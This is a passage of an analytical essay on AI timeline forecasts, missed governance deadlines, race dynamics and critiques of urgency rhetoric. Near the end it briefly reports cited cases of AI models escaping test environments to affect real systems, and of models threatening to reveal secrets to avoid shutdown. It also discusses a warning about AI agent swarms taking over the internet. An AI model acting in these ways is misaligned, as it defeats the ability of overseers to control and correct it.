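Armstrong and Sotala had better support for their claim that nobody should expect AGI forecasts to show much skill. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, but AGI forecasters get no such feedback. Forecasting is also harder if AGI needs a new idea as well as more work. A manager can often estimate how long routine work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters projected the growth of computing power and assumed that AI would follow, without showing that it needed no new ideas.

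The collection also gives a lot of weight to people who published predictions. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. Most thought human-level AI was at least fifty years away, and they were right. Armstrong's rules count a whole poll like this as one prediction, the same as a remark by a single enthusiast.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. This counts equally against being sure that AI will arrive in 2029 and being sure that it won't. Salamon's argument for starting early holds up fairly well under this kind of uncertainty.

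### Surveys and forecasting platforms

*How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a 2009 survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers working on AGI. The median answers, as given in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, were a 10 per cent chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Ben Goertzel helped run the survey, and his own countdown ended in 2016, four years before the date by which the typical respondent gave AI only a 10 per cent chance of passing the test.

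The survey also covered his condition that people really try. Respondents imagined an extra 100 billion dollars of funding (or 1 billion on some forms, because of a misprint), and changed their estimated dates by only a few years. If they were right, more money could not have made ten years enough. They also disagreed about whether AI would first pass a Turing test, do third-grade schoolwork or produce science worthy of a Nobel prize, so they had no agreed sign to watch for. The survey had only 21 respondents, all interested enough in AGI to attend the conference, so it doesn't show what AI researchers in general believed.

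Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked participants at an Oxford conference when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, and got later dates. The medians were 2028 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for 50 per cent and 2150 for 90 per cent. The respondents were again a small, self-selected group.

AI Impacts, the research project where Grace works, has since surveyed far more people, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The 2022 survey gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. The 2023 survey, with 1,714 answers, moved that date to 2047, 13 years earlier.

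But respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their answer was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the answers are 69 years apart. A survey date therefore depends partly on how the question was worded, and the change in answers to the same question between two surveys is probably more informative than either date.

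The forecasts from 2026 give different dates because they define the milestone differently. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the estimate in July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass a short Turing test, do well on some school-style tests and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass a much tougher Turing test and assemble a model car, so it depends on progress in robotics.

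*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gives much later dates for AGI. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions. The institute counts AGI as having arrived only when it outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and most of the institute's panel agrees that it exists.

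Those years also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. It therefore reaches 50 per cent only after 2050, though news reports may give 2050 as the date. The institute has also said elsewhere that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

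Predicted dates have moved both earlier and later. Hinton said in September 2026 that predictions for superintelligence "used to be maybe 30 years, maybe 50 years", and that many researchers now expect it in only a few years, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, but before the end of 2025 he was saying "around 2030". His group's April 2026 update assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months, compared with about seven months measured over 2019 to 2025. The faster rate tends to bring dates forward again.

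Elon Musk also moved his date. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human probably by 2025, and within two years at most. In January 2026 he expected it by the end of 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo had published a detailed model that others could criticise, so they could see what he had changed. It is hard to know whether Musk had any new reasons for his later date.

### Deadlines that passed in 2026

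At the start of December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines for AI and had almost no chance of doing so by the end of the month. In September, Türk was still asking for common safety limits with independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

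Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028. A proposal by seven countries to start negotiating binding rules failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, and Brazil's ambassador said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

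Three days later, Guterres asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). The framework would cover more than weapons, so he wasn't simply moving the old deadline. He was due to leave office at the end of December, so the new deadline will fall during his successor's term.

Governments failed to act by these dates, but that doesn't mean it is now too late. They could still agree on red lines in 2027. The people who called for the 2026 deadline might answer that an agreement will be harder to reach by then, with more capable systems already in use. Campaigners make the same argument about autonomous weapons, some of which they say armies have already used. This would be a gradual loss of leverage, so the choice of any particular deadline would be partly arbitrary. Campaigners need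 a date to get governments to act, but a date chosen for that purpose is weak evidence of when it will be too late.

Hinton said "maybe a year" when asked how long lawmakers have to act. The House of Representatives had just left for the midterm election campaign, and Common Dreams wrote that it was unlikely to take up legislation before a new Congress sat in January 2027. By Hinton's estimate, the new Congress will have only about eight months. Everyone will be able to see whether it passes a law in that time. If it passes one in 2028 and the law works, Hinton was too pessimistic, but if the law fails, people will argue about whether it came too late or was badly written.

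### Scoring the swarm warning

Amodei called the swarm a "worry" and wrote only that it "could be capable" of taking over the internet. If nobody sees such an attack by September 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because a system can be capable of something it never does. Outside evaluators could test the capability on a simulated network, but they would first have to decide what counts as taking over. Business Standard paraphrased the warning as covering "large parts of the internet", which would be easier to take over than the whole.

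The security specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about the danger. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought it would be nearly impossible to take over the entire internet because it has so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at little cost, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company can cut off access to its own models, and attackers who use open ones still have to pay for the computing. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising a few widely used software providers.

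They disagree mostly about the word "entire". The warning about damage is more plausible than the warning about a complete takeover, and a government could have reason to prepare even if only the first is true.

If the companies take Amodei's advice and no swarm appears, people may also conclude that he was exaggerating. This happened with the year 2000 problem, when governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little broke, and people still disagree about how much of the repair was necessary.

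Jacob Coxon's warning is even harder to score. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*). His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Human survival to 2036 would hardly count against Hubinger's estimate, because he thought survival the most likely outcome unless his figure was above 50 per cent. Nobody would be alive to confirm the estimate if AI did kill everyone.

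### Crying wolf

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reported that critics had dismissed warnings as hype before Amodei published his essay. Their complaint is reasonable up to a point, because if people have warned of a danger for sixty years and it hasn't come, listeners should trust the next warning less.

How much missed dates should lower people's trust in the next warning depends on what they believed before. Suppose you think a forecaster is as likely to be reliable as not. When a reliable forecaster predicts something within ten years, it happens 80 per cent of the time. When an unreliable one does, it happens 10 per cent of the time, which is the chance you would have given it anyway. The first warning should therefore raise your estimate to 45 per cent. After one miss, the probability that the forecaster is reliable drops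 to 18 per cent, and after two it is about 5 per cent. A third warning should then raise your estimate of the event from 10 per cent to only about 13 per cent.

Two misses are enough to make the forecaster's predictions nearly useless as evidence, but they don't lower the chance of the event below the 10 per cent you started with. If preparing takes twenty years, a 10 per cent chance that the event comes within ten may still be a good reason to begin. The failure of Goertzel's forecast in 2016 therefore doesn't weaken Salamon's argument, which gave no date.

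When years pass without human-level AI, the estimated chance that it will arrive in the next decade can rise. Someone who was certain in 2000 that it would arrive by 2100, with every year equally likely, would have given each decade a 10 per cent chance. After 26 years without it, their estimate for the next ten years should rise to 10 in 74, or about 13.5 per cent. This depends on being certain that it will arrive by 2100. Someone who thought it might be impossible should have become a little more doubtful that it would ever arrive, at least until AI began to improve quickly.

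In the fable, all the false alarms come from one boy, but the predictions in the table come from different people with different reasons. Hinton became known for his warnings only in 2023, when he left Google, and it would be unfair to distrust him because Voss was wrong about 2017. The charge of crying wolf does apply to anyone who keeps announcing one last chance after another, and to any method that has repeatedly failed, such as projecting computing power without asking whether AGI needs new ideas.

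Sceptics have also misjudged the pace of progress. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the board game Go. A DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

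*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined predictions by both enthusiasts and critics and found that experts were generally overconfident. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that the methods of the time would soon stall, and he was largely right.

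Hut's mistake harmed no one, because no one had to prepare for a computer that plays Go. But if a government delayed preparing for human-level AI because it expected it to take a hundred years, and it arrived in nineteen, the government could lose most of the time it needed.

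## Objections to urgency itself

A warning that time is running out to shape AI can do harm even if it is true. People who hear it may race to build AI first, neglect the damage AI already does, or hand power to whoever sounds most certain. Legislators may pass a bad law because they think there is no time to write a good one. Someone could accept all of Barnett's account of how governments may lose the power to restrain AI and still think that talk of deadlines makes matters worse.

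### Racing to be first

The case for racing uses premises that many cautious people also hold:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first will decide the outcome.
2. Somebody will probably build it soon.
3. It would be far worse for a rival to decide the outcome than for us to do so.
4. We should therefore build it as fast as we can.

People who want a slowdown often argue for the first two premises. A listener who accepts them needs only the third to reach the conclusion, and most governments already believe the third about their rivals.

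In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race, which could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. Avoiding the word "race" would therefore not have ended the competition. But they thought researchers could look for ways of describing AI development that encouraged countries to cooperate.

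Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued the opposite in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. According to Lawfare, he expected AGI as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

He also addressed safety, in a section titled "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", which appears on an Aalborg University reading list. A country that is two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still finish first, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. On this view, racing now allows a country to be careful later. That works only if the leader recognises when to slow down and is willing to do so, and if the rival doesn't speed up in response.

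Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing defeats itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. They add that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of the system, and that it threatens liberal democracy, because a government with overwhelming power over its rivals would also have that power over its own citizens.

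The choice between racing and a joint slowdown depends partly on how likely a country thinks it is to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victory is worth 1, defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent in a race and 10 per cent in a slowdown. A country with an even chance of winning can expect 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 from racing. If S is the value of sharing the result, it can expect 0.9 × S from the slowdown, which is better if S is above about 0.39. But a country that is 90 per cent sure of winning can expect 0.63 from racing, so the slowdown is better only if S is above 0.7. Overconfidence about winning can therefore make a country reject a good agreement. The calculation also assumes that the other side would keep the agreement, which is often what governments doubt most.

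*Safety Not Guaranteed* models the choices of a country that is behind in developing a risky technology. If the country is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it waits to use the technology until it has learned to make it safe, unless it catches up. If it is close behind and the two are very hostile, it gambles on using the technology before it is safe. Catching up then reduces the danger to both countries, because the country that was behind no longer needs to gamble. The result gives Aschenbrenner some support, since a large lead is safer than a small one. But it also suggests that reducing hostility would help, and a country that openly races for supremacy is likely to increase hostility.

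In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they and others ran over four years. They found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These findings are facilitators' observations of a game whose designers chose the rules, so they are better evidence of how players reason under those rules than of what governments would do.

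The objection is serious against the claim that the winner of a race will control the future. It is much weaker against Salamon's version, in which the danger is a machine that nobody controls, so there is no advantage in building it first. People who give Salamon's kind of warning can reduce the risk of encouraging a race by saying that whoever builds the machine first would lose too, although politicians may still remember only the part about power. J. D. Vance's speech in Paris was mostly about keeping the American lead.

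### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), thinks that warnings of catastrophe distract from people whom AI is already hurting. She, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the 2023 pause letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted people such as gig workers, artists and immigrants at "digital border walls" to have a say.

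Gebru and her colleagues agreed that "it is indeed time to act", but they wanted action against the companies' present practices rather than against what they called imaginary digital minds.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the pursuit of AGI to seven connected ideologies, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they argue that these ideologies have roots in eugenics and that the language of safety helps companies avoid accountability. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The history is partly right, because people on the Extropians' mailing list influenced much of what came later. But the label covers both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it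 soon, so it can't explain why they give opposite advice.

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made a simpler complaint. It told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". This argument is incomplete, because both dangers could deserve attention. It also requires that talking about one reduces what people do about the other.

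*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the causal steps required for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, and questions each of them. For example, critics say the talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did attract investment, critics would still have to show that the investment made people neglect current harms.

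Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and ran the experiments between February and June 2024.

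Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

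The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points on the scale shown.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

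Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, because at the usual 5 per cent standard about three hypotheses would appear to be confirmed by chance even if none were true. After the correction, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remain statistically significant. People who read about catastrophe worried more about it, and there was no consistent sign that they worried less about anything else. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

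The second study's −0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The third study was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction, which is a good reason not to make much of the earlier result. However, participants in the second study each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

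These experiments don't test what Gebru and her colleagues mostly fear. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas officials and journalists may hear the same warnings for years. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

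Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated decisions, points out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. To show that this money displaced other work, one would need to know where it would otherwise have gone. A donor interested in existential risk might have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than on auditing software that sorts job applications.

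The British AI Security Institute is a similar case. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes it as working on both catastrophic risks and nearer ones, including bias. But when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. The government did turn away from a present harm, but towards crime and national security rather than specifically towards extinction risk.

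Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way of getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, write that such warnings have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a campaigner who cares only about extinction may do better to talk about unemployment, although voters who want their jobs protected won't necessarily support controls on superintelligence.

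### Who gains from a warning

In an emergency there is little time to consult people, so decisions tend to fall to those who already have a plan, a staff and access to ministers. In AI, many of those people work for the companies that regulation is supposed to restrain.

Karpf makes this objection to Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI. He believes Amodei's worry is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei, he writes, was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks all three steps of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

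Karpf's most specific objection is to Amodei's proposal that companies admit outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn that much from Anthropic's investors aren't independent, and that those who earn a fifth of it will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

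The usual reply is that a speaker's interest doesn't settle whether a warning is true. That interest does affect how much the warning adds to what we already know. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If a company would announce the danger with 90 per cent probability if it were real and 60 per cent if it weren't, the announcement should raise your estimate only to about 27 per cent. If the announcement would harm the company so much that the probabilities were 50 and 5 per cent, your estimate should rise to about 71 per cent. Listeners who distrust the company can also look at evidence that doesn't depend on its word, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

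People on the other side have interests too. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund based on his forecasts, and it manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In its 2023 statement, DAIR described many academics as financially beholden to Silicon Valley. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave few knowledgeable people to listen to.

This reply supports the warning better than the remedy. Many different rules could address the same danger, and a company will prefer the ones that burden it least, even if its leaders are sincere. Karpf wants government to enforce the rules, and mentions that the Federal Trade Commission could already be more aggressive. A legislature could also deal with his point about salaries by charging every AI company a fee that a regulator would use to hire the evaluators. That would take time, so someone who thinks the danger is months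 away could reasonably accept Anthropic's version in the meantime, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the law.

### Laws made in a hurry

Legislators who believe they have one chance to regulate AI may write rules for a technology they don't yet understand, and those rules may be hard to remove. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk levels by their use, on the assumption that officials can identify the dangers in advance. A system in a low-risk category may still do harm when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. Their other example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which applied special requirements to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, on the assumption that more computing power means more danger.

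A threshold like Biden's goes out of date quickly. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a company can match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the calculations, or about 1.1 × 10^25, and the rule won't cover the new model.

Neither example shows that bad rules are permanent. The European Commission can amend the Act's list of high-risk uses without a new law, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order after about fifteen months. For supporters of regulation, how easily he could revoke it was a bigger problem than the risk of bad rules lasting.

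Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer regulators to monitor systems continuously and reclassify them based on what they actually do. This is sensible for a hiring tool, because an official can see the harm, change the rule and compensate the victims, but it helps much less if the first mistake can't be undone.

Whether to wait depends on how much damage a bad law does compared with no law. Suppose a law written today has a 40 per cent chance of being bad, and that a bad law does one unit of damage a year for the five years it takes to replace. The expected damage is 2 units. If legislators wait two years and learn enough to lower the chance to 10 per cent, the expected damage from the law falls to 0.5 units, but there is no law for those two years. Waiting is better only if having no law does less than 0.75 units of damage a year.

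Suppose that any such law expires after two years unless legislators renew it. The expected damage from a bad law is then 0.8 units if they act now and 0.2 if they wait, so waiting is better only if a year without a law does less than 0.3 units of damage. An expiry date therefore strengthens the case for acting early. But a good law can expire too, perhaps when companies have more influence than when it passed.

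California offers an example of waiting. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and made companies liable for certain catastrophic harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study how researchers write about existential risk from AI, criticise the bill as alarmist because it was meant to cover models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked for expert advice. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

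The delay lasted about a year, and no catastrophe occurred in that time for the first bill to prevent. But the second law left out the mandatory testing and the broader liability, so it isn't simply a better-informed version of the first. Someone who thought those parts essential would say that waiting gave California a weaker law.

### How scholars study claims of urgency

Sociologists and historians usually ask instead what people do because of such claims. In the sociology of expectations, a field that developed in the 1990s, researchers study how forecasts about a technology attract money and people, and so change what happens. Moore's law is the standard example. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip companies later used the prediction as a schedule, partly because each expected its competitors to keep to it.

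Researchers in this field typically follow one technology over time, comparing what people promised in grant applications, strategies and news reports with what they later funded and built. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a broadly similar earlier study, which examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. After investing on that basis, they needed returns and had to keep the promises they had made.

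A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027 may bring AGI closer, because investors who believe it pay for more data centres. This makes it harder to judge forecasters by whether their dates came true. But the effect is hard to measure, since nobody can observe the same decade without the forecast, and it is limited, since belief can't remove every technical obstacle.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, looked for the origins of these hopes. He read popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, spent time among researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and studied users of the online world Second Life. He argued that the books share a pattern with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a new one where they will have perfected bodies. He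 also argued that the books' promises helped win prestige and money for research. James Hughes had made a similar comparison at the 2007 Singularity Summit.

Geraci's comparison helps explain why the story appeals to people, but a story can follow an old pattern and still be true. The writers he studied also mostly promised salvation, and his book came out before much of today's technical work on AI safety. The parallel therefore fits Kurzweil better than it fits a researcher who measures how often a model disobeys instructions.

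*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines the habits and institutions through which the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge. It traces the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then looks at four ways the community develops and spreads them: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to the description of Computer Says Maybe's podcast interview with her, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed believes the community sustains itself through a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

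A forum might publish a short timeline, a career adviser might use it to persuade students to change course, and some of those students might go on to write forecasts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes a field that built its own intellectual community outside universities, leaving behind some of their problems and perhaps some of their strengths.

This should affect how much weight outsiders give to agreement within the community. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is only as reliable as that of

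n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about nine. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety researchers, and other groups have shared habits too. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately describe one community and don't examine parallel ones in depth, so we can't tell from their study whether it is more insular than, say, the critics of AI safety.

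Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three rival groups, but they analysed only one text from each: MIRI's "The Problem", the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and DAIR's research philosophy. For each text they asked what future it describes, who gains and loses, what role science plays and how much people can still change. They found that all three rely on what they call "critical juncture logic". Each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy: a global off switch, unregulated markets or grassroots organising.

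Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison is useful because it shows that urgency isn't peculiar to people who fear extinction. But they chose manifestos, which are meant to get readers to act, and academic papers from the same three groups might sound less urgent. They also call the shared outlook deterministic, which seems partly wrong. Someone who says disaster will follow unless governments act is claiming that governments have a choice, as Capoccia and Kelemen's idea of a critical juncture requires. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that their study is a snapshot and that finding out how such ideas reach policymakers would take interviews.

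Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81. They found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons of machines with people, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They also argue that doomsday scenarios imply a "closing window of action", which helps attract media attention.

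They included only peer-reviewed papers in order to examine the most rigorous arguments. This may have excluded those arguments instead, because, as they note, much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. Their search also predates the incidents of 2026. One of their political examples is doubtful too. They say Vance's ties to Thiel and Andreessen helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy, but Vance went to Paris to argue against a focus on safety, and Oldenburg and Papyshev use Andreessen as their example of someone who opposes regulation.

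### Rating urgency one risk at a time

Some of these objections are weaker against claims that don't set a single deadline for AI as a whole. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, from a committee of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposed rating the urgency of each situation separately. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had written about the rhetoric of an AI race eight years earlier, led the work.

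The committee rates urgency by three things: how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads, and how much time is left to intervene effectively. It then rates the possible consequences by how many people they would affect, how long they would last and whether anyone could reverse them. Together the two ratings give four kinds of response:

| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
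|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release and keep the means to intervene |
| **Lower urgency** | Manage routinely and review | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Fraud by impersonation fits the scheme well. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded cases of criminals using AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials and get money or access to accounts. Others have posed as technical support staff. The method is cheap and easy to copy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted about 2,700 media reports of AI incidents of all kinds in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, though press coverage can rise faster than the harm itself. A single fraud usually has a limited effect, so the right response is to warn people quickly, share information between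 banks and platforms, and help the victims.

But "time left to intervene" can refer to a particular payment, which a bank may have minutes to stop, or to fraud in general, where no event will end the chance to act. A government that does nothing about fraud this year can still pass a law next year, and the law will probably work about as well. Fraud is urgent because every month of delay produces more victims, not because governments are losing their ability to reduce it.

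Loss of control over AI is almost the reverse. The committee says real-world exposure has been limited, and it relies mainly on tests and expert judgement. It cites cases in which models crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems, and experiments with fictional companies in which models threatened to reveal secrets to avoid being shut down. It also says the triggering conditions and the likelihood of a catastrophe remain uncertain. But the possible consequences are as widespread and lasting as any could be.

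The committee sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't say how to combine its three factors. That matters, as some invented scores out of ten show:

| | Impersonation fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already occurring | 8 | 2 |
| Speed of spread | 8 | 8 |
| Shortness of the time left for governments to act | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Product | 192 | 144 |
| Highest single score | 8 | 9 |

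The two risks have the same average score, but fraud ranks first if we multiply the scores, and loss of control ranks first if we take the highest one. Multiplying is a poor choice for a danger that may do no harm until it is too late, because a score near zero for present harm can make the total small even when the other scores are high.

Experts don't agree on how to rank AI risks either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If their choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 per cent of the experts would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 and disinformation with 22.1. These top choices mix present harms with future ones, so they give little support to the idea that experts fall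 into two camps.

The World Internet Conference committee nevertheless puts systems that might lead to superintelligence among those that need safeguards before deployment, and says that people should approach even the research cautiously until they have established that it is safe. It must therefore think that the time to intervene is short or that the stakes outweigh the lack of past harm. A government that gave more weight to past harm would put the same risk under long-term monitoring and might act years later.

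Rating each risk separately helps with the distraction objection, since fraud gets its own response whatever people believe about superintelligence. It also lets legislators reserve emergency measures for the risks that need them. But for loss of control, the rating depends almost entirely on how much time is left, and the committee offers no way to estimate that. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to raise the score for present harm, but it is much weaker evidence of when people would lose the chance to prevent something worse.
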